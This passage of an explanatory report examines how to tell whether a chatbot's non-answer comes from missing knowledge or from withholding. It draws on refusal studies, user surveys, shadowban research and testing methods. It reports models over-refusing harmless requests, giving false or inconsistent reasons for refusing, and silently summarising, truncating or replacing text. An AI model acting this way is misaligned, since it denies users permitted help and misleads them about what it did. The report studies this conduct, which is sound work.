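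GPT-5 more often appealed to a principle. It would not repeat the page "Tech bro", which has a section on tech bros' political influence and alignment with Trump. The reasons it gave were that the page contained "recent claims about real people and events that I can't verify" and that it tries not to spread potentially false information. GPT-5 may well have been unable to verify the claims, since some probably concerned events after its cutoff, but it treated this gap in knowledge as a matter of principle. Repeating a text does not require verifying it, and GPT-5 did not apply the principle consistently, since it repeated many other pages about events after its cutoff without objection.

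Some of the legal reasons were also weak. GPT models cited copyright, although Wikipedia's license lets anyone copy its text with attribution. GPT-5 refused the page "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault, on the grounds that the allegations could be defamatory.

Other refusals came as canned messages. DeepSeek's developer interface often returned "Content Exists Risk" and labeled the request invalid, although the researchers had formatted it correctly. A programmer who saw only that label would look for a bug in their own code. GPT-5's equivalent also began with "Invalid prompt", but it included a statement that OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons.

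The refusal rates leave out replies that didn't repeat the full text but didn't openly decline either. DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with a statement of the Chinese government's position. OpenAI's models offered a "neutral" summary, cut out parts of the text, or agreed to repeat all of it and stopped partway. Dai and colleagues call such strategies deceptive and worry that safe completions will make limits on information harder to notice. Yuan and colleagues could argue that a summary helps the user more than a flat refusal. Both can be right if the chatbot makes clear that it is giving a summary and why.

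All these figures come from asking chatbots to copy out a whole encyclopedia article, which few people do. A model may also have learned to avoid copying long texts for reasons unrelated to the subject. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would have refused ordinary questions on these issues. OpenAI has since replaced both of its models.

### Why the stated reason need not be the cause

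A stated reason is the cause of a refusal only if the model would have answered had the reason not applied. Dai and colleagues could check this for length. From mid-August, whenever a model called a text too long, the system tried again with the first 19,000 characters, roughly the median length of the collection. The models repeated some of the shortened texts, so length may have been the obstacle there, or the second attempt may have succeeded by chance. They refused others again, still citing length, even though about half of the original pages were longer than 19,000 characters. Length cannot fully explain these repeated refusals.

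The reason a model gives for refusing can differ from the actual cause because the model can't look up why it refused, just as it can't look up its own training cutoff. Something in the request makes a refusal likely, and the model then produces a reason that resembles the ones in its training examples. If the cause is a filter outside the model, the model may have no information about it.

Changes in wording over time support this. In the test by Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer. The requests were the same, so the difference must come from how the companies trained their models to word refusals. Li and colleagues also found that models often misdescribe their own replies, for instance by announcing a refusal and then answering. They therefore classified each reply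 by what it provided and ignored the model's description of it.

The reason a model gives for refusing seems to depend on the kind of request. The refusals that Li and colleagues collected almost never claimed inability, whereas GPT-4.1 mostly called its Wikipedia task impractical. The two studies used different models and very different requests, but one possible explanation is that a model can cite harm as its reason for refusing a plainly harmful request. An encyclopedia article poses no obvious harm, so the model gives a practical excuse instead. If that is right, claims of inability deserve the most suspicion when the request is harmless and the subject is controversial.

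A chatbot that does not know can also sound like one that will not say. Rathi and Radford chose the refusals that the model in their experiment learned. They could have taught a model with no medical knowledge to say "I'm not allowed to give medical advice" or "I don't know much about medicine". The model would have learned either one equally well, though only the second would give the user the real reason.

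### An announced limit on cryptography

Companies sometimes announce that they are withholding something. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

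The statement names the subject, the purpose and the companies responsible, which is far more than a user learns from "I can't help with that". It does not describe how the new safeguards will appear in conversation, so individual replies may still be hard to interpret. If someone asks Claude Fable 5.2 exactly which weaknesses the companies found, the model probably lacks the information, because its training data end in June 2026 and the details are secret. A web search would not find them either. If the person instead asks it to look for a new weakness, the model might be able to help, but a safeguard might stop it. Both replies could have the same wording, though only the second would be withholding. A student with a textbook exercise on codebreaking might also get that reply if the new filters start out as broad as Fable 5's biology filters.

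## How users explain a non-answer to themselves

In psychology, an attribution is the cause a person assigns to an event. When a chatbot doesn't answer a question, the user has to make an attribution from very little evidence. A common worry is that people mistake a lack of knowledge for suppression, but the best-known case, from July 2024, only partly supports this.

### The shooting that Meta AI would not discuss

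On July 13, 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. By the end of the month, people were posting screenshots of Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook and Meta's other apps, failing to discuss it. Cercone and Swann (2024) described several of them for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In one, Meta AI declined to discuss the assassination attempt, saying, "I don't always have access to the most up-to-date information." The same user then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and got a long reply covering its launch on July 21. Another user asked why Meta AI had so much on Harris and nothing on the shooting. The chatbot answered that the assassination attempt was a "fictional event."

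Google faced the same accusation that week. Its autocomplete suggested no searches about the assassination attempt, and for "president donald" it suggested Donald Duck and a misspelled Ronald Reagan. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump, told millions of followers that Google had a "search ban" on Trump. Donald Trump Jr. accused Big Tech of interfering in the election to help Harris, and Trump urged his supporters to "go after Meta and Google".

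Both companies responded on July 30. In *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president of global policy, wrote that chatbots are not always reliable on breaking news, and that the web had filled with confusion and conspiracy theories after the shooting. Meta had therefore programmed Meta AI to give a generic reply instead of answering questions about the shooting. Kaplan denied any bias, admitted that Meta should have updated the replies sooner, and attributed the chatbot's few outright denials to hallucination, the industry's word for made-up answers. Google said its autocomplete protections related to political violence were out of date. It blamed the missing names on a bug that affected both parties. For instance, typing "President Ba" brought up "President Barbie" and not Barack Obama.

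Users who suspected that someone had stopped Meta AI from answering about the shooting were right. Meta had made that rule because the chatbot could not be trusted on the subject, which was also true. Asking about Harris was a good test because her campaign began eight days after the shooting. A chatbot whose information was merely too old would have missed both, but Meta AI could answer about Harris, so the reason it gave could not be the whole explanation.

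The comparison is much weaker evidence of the motive. A company might have blocked questions about the shooting to help Harris or because it was afraid of spreading conspiracy theories. When three PolitiFact staff members tried the same prompts on July 29 and 30, all three got a summary of the assassination attempt, and one got a reply that wrongly said Harris had not announced a run. That looks more like unreliability than a plan to help Harris, although Meta may already have changed the replies by then. Tim Harper, an election specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, added that deliberately favoring one candidate would risk a political backlash that could hurt a company's business.

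Meta's explanation was short enough to fit in a chat reply, but it came 17 days after the shooting, when many people had already settled on a different explanation. The "fictional event" reply made matters worse because it denied something people had seen on television, much as ChatGPT later denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people draw conclusions like these. The obvious way to do so would be for researchers to show people non-answers whose causes they know, ask them to name the cause, and count how often they mistake ignorance for refusal or refusal for ignorance. Public controversies are a poor substitute, because someone who assumed that Meta AI was out of date had no reason to post a screenshot. The remaining evidence comes from research on related questions.

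### What people think a chatbot does

How people explain a missing answer probably depends on where they think the answers come from. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it responds to a question. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) gives the shares below, from an analysis of the full data on Punya Mishra's blog. The survey did not ask about missing answers, so the last column is only inferred from each belief.

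| What the chatbot does, according to respondents | Share | What a missing answer would then suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Nobody has entered it yet, or somebody has removed it |
| Guesses what words should come next from learned patterns | 28% | The model may not have learned it |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | The writers of the script left it out |
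| Passes the question to a human who writes the answer | 6% | That person does not know or will not say |

Only the second answer counted as correct. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing it and 44% choosing the database.

A person who believes a chatbot looks up its answers in a database can easily accept that the population of a small village is missing. But they would expect any database of current events to include the attempted assassination of a former president, so its absence looks like a deletion. They could also assume that the database is simply due for an update, and the survey can't show which explanation people would choose.

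The database answer is also less wrong than the survey suggests, because a chatbot that searches the web does look things up. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) criticizes academic publishers for a related simplification. Their policies warn authors that a model's training data stop at a certain year, but don't account for whether the product also retrieves current information. Lin cites research in which users confused generating text with searching for it.

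Interviews suggest that many people have no settled view of how chatbots work. One participant in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) thought Gemini "went to Google or maybe the database that Google has". Some interviewees in *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023) believed the chatbot summarized the top search results, and others had no idea. Li, Kim and Lou, who ran focus groups for *Into the black box* (2026), report that people piece their theories together from terms like "machine learning", their own conversations with chatbots, and comparisons with familiar objects.

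Suspicion may come more easily to people who think a chatbot wants something. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 American adults. In it, 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it does not, and 16% were unsure. The margin of error is almost 7 points. People can also blame the company without believing the chatbot has intentions, as Trump's supporters did.

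*Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by CNTI, a center that researches news and technology, is the best evidence that people do not usually suspect suppression. Its participants, in the United States and India, used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. Many worried that a chatbot might rely on outdated or partial information. One asked for a football schedule and got last year's, another noticed that every linked article dated from early 2024, and a third got month-old articles on a fast-moving story. All three treated the gap as a fault they could work around, and responded with a more specific prompt. Interviewees in general were far more forgiving of chatbots than of news media.

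These people noticed the gap because they already knew the subject well, and the missing information was about things like football fixtures. CNTI's interviewees disagreed about whether chatbots are biased, so some might have reacted differently to a gap in political news. The study also gives no frequencies because its method could not support them.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, found more suspicion. They showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive. When a reply wasted participants' time or got in the way of their task, they were more inclined to think someone had designed it that way. They blamed the company, the model, the user, or some mixture. A non-answer also gets in the way, so it might arouse the same suspicion. But none of the scenarios included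 a plain non-answer, and people who are asked whether a reply is manipulative are more likely to look for manipulation.

### Which refusals people dislike most

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) uses a much larger dataset to show how people rate refusals. It analyzes 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user enters a prompt, reads replies from two models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy. "Technical" refusals cite a lack of information or ability, while "ethical" refusals are based on safety, law or propriety. These categories roughly match missing knowledge and withholding.

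| Type of reply | Replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Pasch also adjusted for the two models being compared, the length of their replies and how closely the replies matched the prompt. After these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Replies that mentioned a technical limit but still attempted an answer won 30% of the time, much more often than either kind of refusal.

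Pasch's explanation is that people accept a technical limit as unavoidable, but an ethical refusal seems to judge them. Consistent with this, ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the prompt as unsafe, and only 7% when it did not. About 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts the filter had not flagged, such as requests for jokes or for help cheating in a video game.

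The votes record which reply people preferred but not why, as Pasch acknowledges. They also don't show what people thought had caused a refusal. The classifier assigned the causes, and one of the paper's examples of an ethical refusal is just "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking. A user could have read that as meaning that the chatbot was unable to help.

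If one model in Chatbot Arena says it can't look up today's gold price, a rival without live data can only offer an old or invented figure, but if a model declines to tell a joke, the rival can tell it. Technical refusals might therefore win more often than refusals by choice, even among users who never think about why a model refused. Chatbot Arena also shows both replies side by side, so a user often sees at once that another model answered, a clue that someone using a single chatbot doesn't get.

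The comparisons also predate 2025, and companies have since changed how their models refuse. Apologies were nearly universal in refusals in early 2024 but have almost disappeared. Today's refusals might do better or worse than the ones compared.

If the ranking still holds, companies have an awkward incentive to present a rule as a limitation, because that would annoy people less than admitting to the rule. Li and colleagues draw on theories of human conversation to explain why the stated reason could matter. A speaker who claims to be unable to help takes the responsibility, one who cites a rule passes it to an outside authority, and one who calls the request wrong places it on the person asking. They suggest that the stated reason may affect whether users distrust a model, rephrase the request or change their behavior, but they did not test this on users.

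### Suspicions of shadowbanning

The closest parallel that researchers have studied in depth is shadowbanning, in which a social media platform hides a user's posts from others without telling the user. The user sees only that few people respond, which could also mean that the posts were dull.

Reddit, a site of discussion forums, uses shadowbans extensively. On one of its forums, anyone can post and a bot will reply with whether their account is shadowbanned. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) counted 94,173 such posts by 52,539 users in the decade after the forum opened in 2011. Only 3,247 of the posts, or 3.4%, came from shadowbanned accounts.

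Suchow and colleagues call the other 96.6% false suspicions, which is probably too harsh. Most of these people did not have the ban they were checking for, but Reddit also silently removes individual posts, so some may have been right that the site was hiding something. Others may just have been curious.

The researchers also asked 500 users why they had suspected a ban. The most common reason, which 16% gave, was less engagement than they expected. Another 10.6% had noticed that a post was gone, and 5.5% had written something they thought was controversial. Some had mistaken a technical glitch for a ban. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Nicholas with a similar pattern, in which 44% diagnosed their own shadowban from a drop in engagement and 42% checked from a second account. Checking from a second account is far better because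 it tests whether the post is visible, while engagement can fall for many other reasons, such as the post being dull.

Platforms' denials are not always reliable either. Twitter said it did not shadowban and sometimes blamed bugs for restrictions on users. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, collected data on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles and found the bug explanation statistically unlikely. The restrictions tended to cluster among people who interacted with one another, whereas random faults would have been scattered. An automatic spam filter might produce the same clusters, so the finding is stronger evidence that the restrictions were systematic than that they were politically motivated.

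The 3.4% figure from Reddit can't be applied to chatbots. Nobody knows what share of chatbot non-answers comes from withholding, and the share must vary greatly by subject. Chatbot users also have no bot that will check for them. They do at least get a written reply, although the reason it gives may be wrong.

Suspicion of chatbots can be just as reasonable. Audits have confirmed political filtering in some models, and DeepSeek refused nearly the same Wikipedia pages every time, many of them on subjects sensitive in China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) looks for both "hard" censorship, where a model refuses to describe a political figure, and "soft" censorship, where it leaves things out of the description. One of its examples of hard censorship is the refusal "I do not have access to actual data on people". A user who believed this would think the model didn't know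 the answer.

People can also notice a real pattern of refusals but misjudge which side it favors. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat Wikipedia articles centered on American political figures. Pages related to Joe Biden drew the most refusals, followed by those on Trump and Harris. A Trump supporter who tried only the pages about Trump would have found refusals and could easily have concluded that the model favored the Democrats.

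### How much a message should change a reader's mind

Suchow and colleagues model suspicion as a form of Bayesian reasoning, in which people combine what they already believe with what they observe. On this view a platform can change people's suspicions without changing how it operates, for example by announcing whether it uses shadowbans at all. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's message:

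odds of withholding after the message = odds before × P(message | withholding) / P(message | missing knowledge)

Suppose a reader believes that 20% of non-answers are due to withholding, and the company is as likely to use "I can't help with that" when the chatbot is withholding an answer as when it doesn't know one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the reader's estimate should stay at 20%, however evasive the sentence sounds.

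Suppose the company introduces a "withheld" label. It appears on 90% of the non-answers due to withholding and, by mistake, on 5% of those due to missing knowledge. Out of 100 non-answers, this reader expects 20 to be due to withholding and 80 to missing knowledge. The label would appear on 18 of the 20 and 4 of the 80, so 18 of the 22 labeled non-answers, or about 82%, would be due to withholding. Of the 78 unlabeled non-answers, 2 would be due to withholding, or about 3%.

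A suspicious reader who starts out 80% sure that a non-answer is withholding expects 80 cases of withholding and 20 of missing knowledge in every 100 non-answers. The label will appear on 72 of the 80 and 1 of the 20. Withholding therefore accounts for 72 of the 73 non-answers with the label and 8 of the 27 without it.

| Reader's belief that the cause is withholding | Before | After a message used equally for both | After a "withheld" label | After no label |
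|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 20% | 20% | 82% | 3% |
| Suspicious reader | 80% | 80% | 99% | 30% |

The two readers stay 60 points apart no matter how many times they see the ambiguous message, and each can go on believing that experience supports their view. Introducing the label narrows the gap to about 17 points when it appears and 27 when it does not.

The starting figures are made up, but even a perfect label, one that left a reader 99% sure that a rule exists, would not explain why the rule was made. By July 30, Meta and its critics agreed that Meta had a rule but still disagreed about why it had made it.

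The calculation also assumes that readers trust the company to use the label honestly. Suppose the suspicious reader thinks the company labels only 30% of what it withholds. Of the 80 expected cases of withholding, 56 would then carry no label, along with 19 of the 20 cases of missing knowledge. The reader's estimate that an unlabeled non-answer is withholding would fall only from 80% to about 75% (56 out of 75). To reassure this reader, the company would need someone else to check how often it withholds an answer without labeling it.

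## How to test which cause is at work

One non-answer seldom reveals its cause, but a pattern across several can. A model that lacks knowledge tends to fail on events after its effective cutoff and on facts that few web pages mention, whatever the subject. When a rule blocks the answers, the failures cluster on a subject and can include old and famous events. An outsider can look for these patterns by comparing answers to different questions, without seeing the training data or system prompt.

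### A matched comparison

The most informative comparison pairs each sensitive question with a neutral one about an equally obscure fact from the same date. In a hypothetical example, a tester suspects that a chatbot withholds information about protests in one country. With web search off, the tester asks 100 questions about protests that took place before the model's effective cutoff and 100 about later protests. The tester pairs each question with a neutral one, such as a question about a sports result from the same month and region that appeared in about as many news articles.

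| Non-answers (invented numbers) | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Questions about protests | 60 of 100 | 91 of 100 |

The neutral questions measure how often the model gives no answer for ordinary reasons, mostly missing knowledge. For events before the cutoff, those reasons would account for about 10 of the 60 non-answers about protests, leaving 50 related to the subject. With samples of this size, chance could move that gap by about 11 points either way. If a user gets no answer to one of these older protest questions, the probability that the subject was the reason is roughly 50 in 60, or 83%.

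The gap is only 11 points after the cutoff, but the same rule could have produced the gaps before and after it. Before the cutoff, the model could have answered about 90 of the protest questions, and it declined 50 of those, or 56%. After the cutoff, it could have answered only 20, and 56% of 20 is 11. Because a model can't withhold what it hasn't learned, a tester who asked only about recent events would see little sign of the rule.

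The gap shows that the subject matters, but a rule is only one possible reason. Someone may have deleted articles about the protests before the developer collected the training text. If the model's answers about protests are also wrong more often than its neutral answers, sparse training text becomes a more likely explanation. Equal accuracy is less informative, because a model that is good at abstaining would decline the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

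### The same request in a different place

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran an experiment close to this design. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

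| Share of requests refused, in English | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

No model can have learned anything about an invented city, so if missing knowledge had caused the refusals, the models should have refused requests set in invented places most often. Instead, the four Chinese models refused those requests only a third as often as requests set in China. When Liu and colleagues asked these models to distinguish political criticism from attempts to organize people, instead of helping with the requests, three completed the task and labeled 95% of the criticism correctly. Yet together the four models refused 42% of the requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone.

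This is strong evidence that the models withheld help, but weaker evidence that they withheld information, because drafting a petition takes few facts. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, so the pattern doesn't by itself point to a Chinese rule. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of training data, safety training and company policy.

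Comparing a model with itself works better than comparing models from different countries. Liu and colleagues also compared Chinese models with American ones. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' by 18 points more for political requests than for other harmful ones. But when the researchers shuffled the country labels among the eight models, 24% of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini removed the 18-point difference.

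### Censorship or a gap in the training text

Chinese models are a difficult case because censorship removes text from the Chinese web before developers collect it, and regulations in force since August 2023 also require companies to restrict what their models produce. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) examined whether gaps in the training text could explain the models' refusals. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time.

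The first test compared how often models refused in Chinese and in English. If missing Chinese training text were the cause, a model should refuse far less often in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. The training text therefore can't easily explain that whole gap.

For the second test, Pan and Xu picked 30 less sensitive questions, and the gap between the two groups of models shrank. They take this as evidence against explanations based on data, technology or the market. The evidence against the data explanation is weaker than it looks. They had confirmed that information on these 30 topics was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, so Chinese training text probably covers them well too. Models would therefore refuse these questions less often whether the cause was a rule against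 sensitive subjects or a lack of text about them. Pan and Xu do accept that training data may be part of the cause.

ChatGLM, one of the four Chinese models, came out before the 2023 regulations took effect, and it refused least. That fits the idea that regulation increases refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain the difference.

A model that answers in one language and refuses in another gives more direct evidence. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, gave detailed answers to all 32 of his sensitive questions in English, so it had evidently learned the facts. But in Chinese, it refused questions about the Tiananmen Square killings, censorship and Hong Kong.

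When the model answers in both languages but with a different slant, training text is a plausible cause. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found more opinionated replies to questions in Traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in the Simplified characters of mainland China. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is among the paper's examples, has no obvious reason to set different rules for two ways of writing the same language, so the model probably picked up the difference from what people write in each.

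Frank also varied the tone of the questions. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative versions, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator, while some Chinese models refused even "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Refusing the neutral question suggests a rule about the topic, whereas refusing only the provocative version may just reflect caution about inflammatory language.

These comparisons are unreliable with only a few questions. Frank paired each sensitive question with a Western parallel, for example Tiananmen with the Kent State shootings, and first screened models with eight pairs. In that screening, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 appeared to censor the Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than the Western ones. With 32 pairs, the difference fell to 9 points. Baidu's ERNIE appeared to censor the Western topics 50 points more often in the screening, but the Chinese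 topics 74 points more often with 32 pairs.

### Identical wording and repeated runs

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study from April 2025 by Noels and colleagues at Ghent University, uses the form of a refusal as a clue to its source. It covers 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. The researchers asked them to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages each, and analyzed 156,486 replies. Of these, 3.3% were refusals, which they sorted into three types:

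- *Error refusals*: the service returns an error message and no reply. Only DeepSeek and Gemini did this.
- *Canned refusals*: exactly the same text comes back for many different people. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT did this, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan did so rarely.
- *Generated refusals*: the wording varies, so a second language model has to recognize them as refusals. Every model produced some.

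Errors and canned text probably come from a filter, because a model that writes its own reply rarely repeats itself word for word. They are good evidence that a rule exists, but they don't show that the model could have answered, since a filter can also block questions on subjects the model never learned about.

A user who sees a canned message only once can easily misread it. When Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots on the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo, none gave any information. One replied, "I'm not able to answer this question for the time being", and suggested changing the subject. That sounds like a temporary problem until the user sees the same sentence for other sensitive topics.

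Generated refusals are harder to interpret. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that some came from models that said they did not know the person, which may have been true. Their second model also counted a Gemini reply as a refusal when Gemini had pointed out that there are two famous people called Michael Collins. The researchers say that intent is often impossible to assess, and they use "censorship" without implying that anyone acted deliberately. They suggest that declining could be a sign of censorship, because the model could have made something up instead. That argument is weak, since developers train models to decline rather than make something up.

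Repeating a question in a new conversation helps, but a filter may still be at work even if the chatbot doesn't refuse every time. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested the websites of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025. They asked 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. When a filter blocked the question itself, it generally did so every time. Filters that checked the answer were far less consistent. Of the 349 questions with blocked answers, only 29 had their answers blocked in all five runs, because the model writes a slightly different answer each time and only some versions contain something the filter catches.

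### Replies that leave something out

Counting refusals can miss a large part of what a chatbot withholds. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models avoided helping without openly refusing in 23% of their replies to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Frank found that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B refused 25% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while two Qwen3.5 models refused none but followed the government's narrative even more closely.

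Noels and colleagues looked for silent omissions by comparing how different models described the same person. A second model checked each description for references to crimes, human rights and development goals, and noted whether the person had advanced or harmed them. If at least 80% of the models mentioned an accusation or achievement, the researchers counted its absence from another model's description as an omission. Among 310 people from one group of developed countries whom most models linked to a crime, GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9%.

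Agreement among models shows that information is widely available, but a model that omits it may still not have learned it. The model may also write shorter answers, as several of the models with high omission rates did. Most of the models in the comparison were Western, so a non-Western model could look evasive because it has different priorities. The models agreed on an accusation or achievement for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so the method had little data where omission would be most interesting.

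A model's visible reasoning can provide evidence about the model itself. Before it answers, DeepSeek-R1 writes out intermediate steps that a user can read. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked it to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored and on 20 unrelated ones. For each topic they calculated

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

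Twelve of the 646 questions produced an error or a blank. In another 72, about 11%, the relevance was zero, meaning the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer used none of its words. This did not happen with any of the 20 unrelated topics. A count of refusals would have missed these 72 answers. The reasoning shows that the model had processed the question before it wrote about something else.

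That does not show that the model knew the facts. The topic words come from the question, so reasoning that only restated the question would contain them. The comparison group is also small. Even if 11% of unrelated topics had the same problem, a sample of 20 would contain no examples about one time in ten. However, relevance scores overall were significantly lower for the censored topics, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The method works only where a company shows the model's reasoning, which many outside testers cannot see.

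### Whether a search fills the gap

If a chatbot can't answer from memory but answers after a web search, it probably lacked the information. If it searches, finds relevant pages and still declines, withholding becomes more likely. This check can mislead, though, because search results may contain words that set off a filter. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek answered 88% of questions when it skipped the search and only 22% when it completed one, excluding questions that a filter blocked at the start. DeepSeek decided when to search, so it may have searched mainly for the more sensitive questions. Baidu's chatbot, by contrast, answered far more often after a completed search.

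### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking a chatbot why it did not answer is an unreliable test, because a model has no record of the cause. GPT-4.1, for example, gave a false explanation when it claimed that Wikipedia pages were too long to repeat. In one of Noels and colleagues' examples, a Mistral model declined to describe Clara Petacci, Mussolini's companion, saying that its training data ended in 2023. But Petacci died in 1945, and the researchers' data had misspelled her name as "Clara Petei", which is a much better explanation.

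The model's account is even less useful when a filter blocks the reply. In the test by Ablove and colleagues, Qwen's model correctly answered "Who is the leader of China?" with Xi Jinping, but a filter then removed the answer. The user saw a message about "an issue connecting" to the model and a content security warning. The model did not remove the answer, so it had no refusal to explain. A notice from the company's interface is usually better evidence than the model's own words because it can come from the component that blocked the reply, although in this case only the security warning was accurate.

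Asking a model in advance what it can discuss has similar problems. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) reduced each politically sensitive prompt to a question of the form "Can you answer questions about" its topics, and counted any refusal of this harmless version as censorship. GPT-4o refused 37% of the original prompts and 7% of the reduced ones, so most of its refusals depended on how a prompt was worded. But the paper also lists limited knowledge as a reason for refusing, and the test can't separate a model that says "no" because it lacks the knowledge from one that says "no" for political reasons. FinDendro showed how unreliable models' claims about their own knowledge can be.

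### Checks that take a few minutes

Pan and Xu once asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, and it refused. A traveler who got that reply could try the following:

1. Compare the date of the information with the developer's stated cutoff, not with the date the chatbot gives. Mutianyu has been a tourist site for decades, so the cutoff can't be the problem. It could be for this month's ticket prices.
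2. Look for a list of sources, which shows that the chatbot searched, and for any notice outside the reply itself.
3. Ask the same question about something similar but no better known, such as another section of the wall. If the chatbot gives detailed advice about that one, it probably has information about Mutianyu as well.
4. Repeat the original question in two or three new conversations and compare the wording. If the same sentence comes back, ask about an unrelated sensitive subject to see whether it appears there too.
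5. Try another company's chatbot and an ordinary search engine. If neither finds anything, the information may not be online.

The results of a few attempts may be due to chance. A model that refuses a question 75% of the time, as GPT-4.1 did with one Wikipedia page, will refuse it three times in a row 42% of the time, which is easy to mistake for a fixed rule. Asking several similar questions is more informative than repeating one many times.

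The traveler might well establish that something about Mutianyu triggers the refusal, but not what it is. Pan and Xu suggest that the cause may be nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong, but this is a guess that only DeepSeek could confirm.

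## What experiments show about explaining a non-answer

Few people will run five checks to find out why a chatbot did not answer. It would be easier if the reply gave the reason. Several experiments since 2024 have tested how people react to different kinds of refusal, with and without a stated reason. They mostly measure whether people like the reply and trust the system, rather than whether people correctly understand why the chatbot did not answer.

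### How people rate different refusals

Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four ways for a chatbot to turn down a request:

- *Baseline*: a brief statement that it can't help.
- *Factual*: a denial followed by a reason.
- *Diverting*: a denial with an offer to discuss something related.
- *Opinionated*: a denial that stresses how inappropriate the request is.

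One study tested "cannot" refusals, where the request was beyond the model's technical abilities, and another tested "should not" refusals, where a policy forbade the request. Participants found the bare denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting denial.

A reply that redirects users gives them something else to try, which may matter more to them than a reason. But "I can't provide specifics" could mean either that the chatbot doesn't know or that a rule prevents it from answering. Each study dealt with only one of these causes, so comparing reply styles within a study can't show whether people would have told the two causes apart.

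Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested a kind of refusal that is harder to notice. They gave 480 Americans eight exchanges each, with a motive to imagine for every question. Someone asking how companies prevent network intrusions, for example, was either an IT specialist protecting an employer or a hacker looking for a way in. Four of the eight questions got a full answer. The other four got a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, and what the researchers call partial compliance. Participants rated every reply on seven-point scales. Adding the measured effect of each refusal to the figure for a full answer gives these approximate averages:

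| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | How transparent it seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
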